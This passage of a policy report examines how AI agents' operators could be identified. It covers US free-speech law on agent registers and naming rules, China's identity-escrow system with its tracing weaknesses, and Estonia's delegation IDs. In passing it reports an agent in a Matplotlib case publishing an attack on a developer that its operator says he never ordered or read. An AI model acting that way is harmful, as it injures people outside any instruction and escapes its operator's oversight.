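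California's definition also fits agents poorly. It covers an account if "all or substantially all" of its actions or posts are not the result of a person. If Ana writes half of her posts and her agent writes the rest, the account probably isn't a bot. If she gives the agent a one-line instruction and it writes every post, a judge would have to decide whether the posts are the result of a person. A newer law could apply to each post instead, but it would still have to say how much help from software requires a label.

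Congress has been considering disclosure rules of its own. Warner is a sponsor of the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), introduced five days before his agent draft. Another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would combine chatbot disclosures with age verification. Coleman (2026), in slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, lists labels and watermarks among the requirements that may conflict with the rule against compelled speech, and adds that courts often strike down disclosures that are subjective or overly burdensome. A short label such as "This account is automated" is neither, so it should be easier to defend than a duty to publish an assessment of the harm an agent might do.

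### Whether an agent's post is anybody's speech

A state might try to avoid all these cases by arguing that AI output is not speech. The first court to consider the question left it open. A Florida mother had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge wrote that, at that stage of the case, she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains. The parties settled before she decided whether the output was speech.

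The mother had argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human intention to communicate. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, she relied partly on a case in which a federal appeals court refused to consider whether a city had violated the free speech of Blackie, a talking cat, because a cat is not a person. Her argument also has some support from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a platform's owner makes a protected choice if it leaves an AI model to decide which posts are hateful.

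FIRE, a free-speech group, responded that the Florida judge had broken with a long tradition of protecting new media. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected. *The Listener's First Amendment* proposes asking whether the output meant something to the person who received it, which avoids deciding whether a machine can intend anything. It acknowledges the danger that companies could then use listeners' rights to attack ordinary consumer protection.

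Courts are still divided on related questions. In August 2026 a California judge refused to block a law on "addictive" feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed reflects the user's own interests and is not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on another case in which OpenAI is relying on the First Amendment. The widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband.

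These disputes matter less for many agents than for chatbots. If Ana tells her agent to complain about a late train, she is using software to say something of her own. Her right to speak, and to withhold her name, does not depend on whether the software has rights. The operator in the Matplotlib case would have a weaker claim, because they said they neither ordered nor read the post attacking Scott Shambaugh. Readers might still have an interest in receiving posts like that one. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans ask the post office for "communist political propaganda" sent from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not decide whether the foreign senders had any.

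A website usually can't tell whether a post is the operator's own opinion or something the agent generated. A naming rule that applied to every agent would therefore affect a great deal of human speech, even if a court held that speech produced by software acting on its own is unprotected.

### Would Warner's register survive?

The government's best argument is that the register takes away no existing right, because agents have no general right to enter large platforms today. Congress can set reasonable terms for a right it creates. Ana could still post by hand under a pseudonym, and if she registered, her readers would not have to see her name. The duties also apply regardless of what an agent posts, and self-attestation might make registering as easy as filling in a form. Goodman thinks the draft avoids the most serious First Amendment arguments by focusing on commerce.

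However, the draft covers more than commerce. Agents could manage "user-generated content", and the covered platforms include social networks, so a registered agent could argue about politics. The best argument against the register starts with this political speech. The Supreme Court has long held that a government may not make people give up constitutional rights in exchange for a benefit, even one it never had to offer. Ana could argue that she has to put her name on a federal list to use a tool her neighbour can use without registering. As in the donor case, the government would collect many people's names to find a few wrongdoers.

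Goodman also points out that the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which makes the FTC less independent. This strengthens Ana's case. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down parts of a law on newspaper rack permits because it gave a mayor too much discretion over who received one. The draft allows deregistration only for breaking its rules, but some of those are vague, such as the duty to avoid "reasonably foreseeable harm to the user". Someone whose agent criticises the president might worry about how his appointees would interpret that duty. The government could answer that *Lakewood* concerned a permit to distribute newspapers, whereas this register would mostly cover shopping and other everyday tasks.

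Courts would probably uphold the register for companies whose agents shop or handle money, because customers need protection from disloyal agents. The register is most vulnerable when applied to people who run their own agents only to read and post, because the government has little reason to protect a user from a provider when they are the same person. Exempting these people would remove much of the constitutional risk while barely weakening the law, although platforms would need another way to limit abusive traffic from exempt agents.

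A platform might sue before Ana did, arguing that the government can't force it to admit agents. *Moody* protects a social network's choices about which posts to carry. But the draft gives an agent no greater rights than its user, so the network could still delete the agent's posts under the rules it applies to everyone. In the 1990s the Court also applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, and eventually upheld the law. A social network would have a stronger claim if the FTC used the interface rules to interfere with moderation.

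### Would a law naming every operator survive?

Suppose a state required every agent that posts online to display its operator's legal name. The state's best argument is that this regulates a tool, not a person, since anyone could still post anonymously by typing the words herself. The state could add that an agent lets one person speak as thousands, which Margaret McIntyre could not do with her leaflets, and that a "bot" label would not have told Shambaugh whom to sue. Some naming rules are also lawful. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld a requirement that certain televised election advertisements identify who was responsible for them.

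The best argument against it is that the rule would cover posts on every subject, from restaurant reviews to complaints about the police. *Citizens United* concerned advertisements that mentioned candidates shortly before an election. *McIntyre*, which protects anonymous leaflets, is much closer to Ana's complaint about the trains. The incidental-burden argument from *Paxton* would not help the state, because the state may not keep any part of her complaint from any reader.

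The state would also have trouble explaining why less intrusive rules were not enough. It could require a label, limit how many posts each person's agents can make, or have an intermediary hold the name until a court asked for it. A court applying strict scrutiny would probably strike down the law because these alternatives exist. They would also weaken the state's case under intermediate scrutiny, since the rule burdens everybody to reach those who post in bulk or break the law.

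Typing their own posts may not be an adequate substitute for everyone who uses an agent. Someone who writes poorly in English, or whose disability makes typing difficult, may depend on an agent to take part in a public argument. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a town's ban on most signs at people's homes, although residents could have printed leaflets instead. The Court did not consider the alternatives adequate substitutes for such a cheap and convenient way to speak.

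Courts would probably strike down a law that requires every AI agent to name its operator. A version limited to agents that sell things would have a much better chance of surviving, because customers have good reasons to know who is taking their money.

### Liability instead of names

Congress could also assign liability for the damage AI agents cause without requiring their operators to identify themselves. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley said he would introduce legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). This put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Liability can apply to AI output even if it counts as speech. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) argues that whether a law can impose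 it depends on the law's purpose and how enforcement would affect speech.

A liability rule would not require Ana to identify herself to the government or her readers, so she would have no compelled-disclosure claim against it. But a company that had to pay for its customers' misuse of agents would want to know who those customers were, and might ask all of them for passports. The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so Ana would find it much harder to challenge a company's identity check than a state's.

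## China's national identity system for AI agents

China has built a national system for AI agents that hides operators' names from websites but lets investigators recover them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this form of identity escrow works.

Insiders wrote the paper. The lead author, Yifan He, runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work for the State Information Center (SIC), which holds the majority stake, and for two other government bodies involved. They wrote the paper before the system's planned launch, so it contains no figures on use, and outsiders can't inspect the system to check the paper's account. But the authors are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses.

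### Linking an agent to a person

Mei, an imaginary user in Chengdu, has an agent on her laptop that books trains. She would link it to her identity like this:

1. Mei opens SIC's app, which sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The service checks who she is, partly by scanning her face.
2. The service tells SIC that she is a real person and supplies a "pairwise reference", a number that stands for Mei only between the ministry and SIC. Any other organisation would get a different number for her. SIC doesn't learn her name, and issues her a digital identifier.
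3. Mei installs a connector, a program from SIC that her agent works through. The agent has a private key, which never leaves it, and a matching public key, which she registers with SIC.
4. SIC signs a credential that ties Mei's identifier to the agent's public key. The credential contains neither her name nor the pairwise reference.
5. CNNIC, China's internet registry, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address.

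Mei does the face scan only once. To add another agent, she registers its key and gets a new credential. A company that runs agents goes through the business register instead of the police ministry.

When the agent orders a ticket, the connector uses the credential to generate a new proof for that request. The train company can check that a verified person is behind the agent without learning who that person is, and it keeps the proof as evidence.

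| Who | What they hold | Can they link the agent to Mei's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Her name and the pairwise reference | Not alone, because it has no list of her agents |
| SIC | The pairwise reference, her identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Not alone, because it has no names |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | No |
| The train company | The agent's address and its proofs | Not from the proofs, though the ticket order may contain her name |
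| Several companies together | The agent's activity across all their sites | Not from the proofs, though the activity may give her away |
| An authority that compels the ministry and SIC | Both halves of the link | Yes |

A hacker who broke into the train company's records would therefore get no identity documents, unlike the hackers who stole data from Korean websites while the real-name law was in force.

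This separation already existed in the ministry's service, which let people prove to ordinary websites that they were real. The regulation that governs the service, 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), provides for network numbers made of letters and digits that contain no readable identity information. According to He and colleagues, the service can also disclose people's names to specially authorised government agencies, but they chose the anonymous option. What SIC learns therefore depends partly on a choice that the government could presumably change.

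### Tracing an agent back to its operator

If Mei's agent defrauded the train company, investigators would start with the proof the company kept, which identifies the agent. They would order SIC to hand over the pairwise reference for that agent, then order the ministry to turn the reference into a name. SIC wouldn't learn the name, and the ministry's identity service wouldn't learn which agent had prompted the request, so a corrupt employee at either agency couldn't complete the trace alone.

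He and colleagues stress that the separation is institutional, not cryptographic. The rules require each agency to wait for a valid legal order, but no technical control stops it from answering an improper one. Both agencies belong to the same state, so a government that can compel both can identify anybody. Each agency may log its own step, but no one can currently combine the logs to review a whole trace, because that person would hold both halves. Nobody tells Mei about the trace either. Elsewhere they call the path of a trace "auditable", which is hard to reconcile with these admissions.

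The separation may be even weaker in criminal cases. Law-enforcement authorities are among those allowed to trace an agent, and the Ministry of Public Security, which already holds the names, also runs the police. If the police are investigating Mei's agent, SIC may be the only outside body they need to trace it.

The records could also be searched in reverse. An official who started with Mei's name could get her reference from the ministry, a list of all her agents from SIC, and then those agents' proofs from every company they had visited. A system meant for tracing one harmful act could thus be used to trace a person's activity across many companies. SIC can already link all of Mei's agents because they share her pairwise reference, and He and colleagues admit that this profile is "one compelled disclosure away from a name".

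They raise the objection that their own system could amount to "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that linking is voluntary, that companies never hold the names and that neither agency can trace anyone on its own. But they concede that the design is defensible only where something credibly constrains the tracing authority. Where courts can't do that, they advise against deploying escrow.

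They decline to say whether China passes this test because they consider it a legal question beyond their expertise. China probably doesn't pass, at least in political cases. Its courts officially work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the paper gives no evidence that a judge would refuse a trace the Party wanted.

### Does a victim need the operator's name?

The paper argues for tracing by comparing four ways to hold agents accountable. People can watch what agents do, give them public reputations, prevent harmful actions, or trace those actions to a person or organisation. He and colleagues argue that only tracing, which they call attribution, gives a harmed person a legal remedy. A victim could have a complete record of an anonymous agent's fraud and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation can warn future customers but doesn't compensate people already harmed, and no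 safeguard prevents every harmful action.

That is right if the only possible defendant is an operator nobody can find, but there are often others. The woman in the *Russmedia* case sued the marketplace, not the unidentified advertiser. A bank can sometimes reverse a card payment. Many countries have funds that compensate people injured by untraceable drivers. In each case somebody identifiable has to pay, though not necessarily the person who did the harm. The argument therefore shows that victims need somebody to claim against, but not that every agent needs a traceable operator.

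A name may not be enough either, because the operator may deny having ordered the harm, as in the Matplotlib case, or may have no money. He and colleagues accept part of this, noting that the "definite" person a trace identifies may not be the one responsible.

Under He and colleagues' system, victims also can't unmask an operator themselves. They have to get the authorities to start a trace, which officials may not bother to do for someone who has lost only the price of a train ticket. He and colleagues defend this restriction as necessary to protect privacy, because a procedure that let victims identify operators would also help companies that wanted to exploit people's identities.

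But the paper is inconsistent about how widely officials should use the power. It includes breach of contract among the harms for which attribution provides a remedy, but later gives tracing in civil disputes as an example of function creep, the gradual spread of a surveillance power beyond its original purpose. If officials trace people only for serious crimes, many victims of the harms the paper lists will get no remedy, but if they also do so for ordinary contract disputes, identifying people will become routine.

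The system also weakens some remedies that don't require knowing a person's name. The train company can block Mei's agent, but she can link a new one and return. SIC could cut off all her agents on every service by cancelling their credentials, which would take effect the next time a service checked a proof. It is supposed to do so only when an authorised government agency formally asks. He and colleagues say it is not settled which agencies qualify or how anyone could appeal. If Mei had a separate pseudonym for each site, as some designers of age checks have proposed, the train company could ban her itself instead of relying on the state.

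More broadly, the paper defends some means of lawful tracing as unavoidable, arguing that no country that has addressed the question lets agents act anonymously when their actions have legal consequences. Its banking example supports this, because banks everywhere have to verify who their customers are. The paper also cites the legacy of the EU's Data Retention Directive, which is an odd choice because the EU's highest court struck the directive down in 2014 for interfering too much with privacy. Neither example is very relevant to an agent that only reads or posts.

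### Front men and shared keys

A fraudster could pay or threaten someone else to take the face scan. A trace would then lead to the person who was scanned, not the fraudster. He and colleagues expect a black market in such front men, as other real-name systems have produced. They concede that checking each person only once makes this cheaper, because one front man could link any number of agents.

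SIC could at least detect this, because it would find thousands of agents under a single pairwise reference and could investigate. With the EU's age-check app, nobody can tell that thousands of anonymous proofs came from one lender. The same stable reference that lets SIC profile Mei would expose the front man. Giving each agent its own reference would end the profiling, but it would also hide the front man and, as He and colleagues note, make it harder to cancel all of one person's credentials.

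Agents that start other agents cause a smaller problem. If Mei's agent creates several sub-agents that use the same connector, they share the connector's key, and their proofs look identical. A trace still leads to Mei, which is what a victim mostly cares about. But Mei couldn't use the proofs to show which sub-agent had gone wrong, which might matter if she wanted to blame the company that made it.

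An operator planning a fraud can also choose not to link the agent. The paper says that a person who never links an agent "is not responsible for it". That can't be right as a general legal rule, because someone who uses an unlinked agent to steal is still responsible for the theft. Such a rule would also reward the operators investigators most want to find.

### What threshold cryptography would add

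Cryptographers have worked on this problem for decades. He and colleagues trace the term "identity escrow" to a 1998 paper by Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank. They consider a 2006 design by Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath the closest to their own. That design lets only law enforcement learn a name, but it relies on threshold cryptography, in which several parties hold shares of a secret and a minimum number must cooperate to use it.

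Suppose five bodies hold shares and any three can recover Mei's name. In the classic method, the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each body knows one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and so the secret. With only two points, every possible secret still fits some parabola, so two bodies that pool their shares learn nothing about it. Practical systems apply this method to very large whole numbers, and can let the bodies decrypt one record together without any of them seeing the full key.

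China's system also needs two bodies to cooperate, but each holds an ordinary list. Anyone who copied both lists could identify every linked operator without asking either body again. Under a well-designed threshold system, a stolen copy of the encrypted records would be useless without enough shares of the key. Three of the five bodies would have to take part in every trace, so they would notice if the government asked for a million names. Some of the bodies could be outside the government, such as a lawyers' association.

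He and colleagues concede that a threshold system would resist abuse better. They object that managing shared keys for a whole country is difficult, that absent keyholders could delay a legitimate trace, that the ministry's identity service would have to be rebuilt, and that the state would probably appoint the keyholders anyway. The last objection is the strongest, because five obedient agencies would protect Mei from the government little better than two do, though a threshold system would still protect her better from thieves.

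Speed is probably not the obstacle. *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a distributed system took 8.35 seconds to generate its keys and 9.7 milliseconds to issue a credential. The tests did not cover recovering names, but a country would do that far less often than it would issue credentials.

A more basic objection applies to every kind of escrow. In reports from 1997 and 2015, Hal Abelson and other security researchers warned that giving governments special access to protected data creates a concentrated target for attackers, adds dangerous complexity and sets a precedent for other governments. Splitting the records between two agencies solves the first problem, according to He and colleagues, because each half of the link is useless without the other. The split does mostly protect names. But a thief who took only SIC's list would know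 which agents belonged to the same person, and if one of them had booked a doctor's appointment in Mei's name, the thief could infer that the others were hers too. The design does not resolve the concern about precedent, as He and colleagues admit.

### Voluntary in law, harder to refuse in practice

When He and colleagues wrote, no Chinese law required operators to link their agents through this system, but a service may turn away an agent that has no proof. They acknowledge that the pressure to link grows as more services ask for a proof. If one ticket seller demands one, Mei can use another or book the ticket herself, but an unlinked agent isn't much use to her if the railways, banks and hospitals all do the same.

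The system's privacy could increase this pressure. A website that asks for passports loses customers and has to protect what it collects. Asking for one of these proofs is much less of a burden, because the connector supplies it automatically and the website never holds a name. Websites that don't ask may also attract the agents that others have turned away, and then start asking too. The requirement could spread to most of the internet without any official ordering it. People whom the face scan wrongly rejects would be shut out, and He and colleagues note that face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

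They say a compulsory system would be "categorically different" and would need a new assessment. Official policy is moving towards registration but does not yet require it. In May 2026 three government bodies issued guidelines on agents, according to Xinhua (2026). One of them, the National Development and Reform Commission, oversees SIC. Under the guidelines, as translated in *China's First Policy Framework for AI* (2026), officials are to "explore" a platform that would register agents, manage their digital identities and let people look up their developers.

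### The launch and a rival network

He and colleagues expected the system to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. By early December there appeared to be no public report that it had, though it may have opened without an announcement. They have promised to publish how often officials use the tracing power, if the government allows it. They warn that a low number could mean either that the system deters misuse or that hardly anyone has joined.

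A different Chinese network, easily confused with the first, has also opened. It registers agents, checks their identities and helps them find one another. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, began a trial in Xiamen on 18 September, after an earlier one in Beijing, the local newspaper 厦门日报 reported in *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). Li Bingqi of CAICT said people need to know whom an agent represents and who is responsible if something goes wrong. He also said the network would give China more influence in writing the rules for agents. In October the network opened to applications from companies, universities and developers, the financial newspaper 证券时报 reported in *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

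China has also published national guidance on how agents should identify themselves and work together. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes seven "guiding technical documents", announced on 26 June and intended partly to make agents easier to trace. According to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), officials issued more than 2,000 agent identity codes under these documents within a month. Neither report mentions hiding operators' names or dividing the records between agencies, so the design that He and colleagues describe may not become the usual one even in China.

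### Estonia's plan for agent IDs

Estonia is focusing on what an agent is allowed to do. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan for "AI ID codes", according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). With this state-backed delegation credential, people and companies could give an agent limited powers, such as viewing data without changing it or preparing payments up to a set amount, so they would no longer have to give it access to everything. The Chinese credential shows that somebody is responsible for an agent, but the paper describing it includes no comparable way to show what that person has allowed the agent to do.

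The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) is working out how public services would check these powers. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project that runs until April 2028. The project separates looking up information, taking an action, and getting a person's approval or signature, so permission to read someone's tax records wouldn't automatically let an agent file a return. People must be able to withdraw a permission, and officials must be able to establish what an agent did and on whose authority. As of October 2026, RIA had not settled the detailed design.

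Neither Estonian plan includes a way to hide the operator's name. Hiding it would rarely make sense for public services, because an office can't issue a building permit without knowing who is applying. But the government also wants agents to act for people and companies more widely, such as by preparing payments. If shops and social networks began to accept the same IDs, Estonia would have to decide whether they could see the name too.
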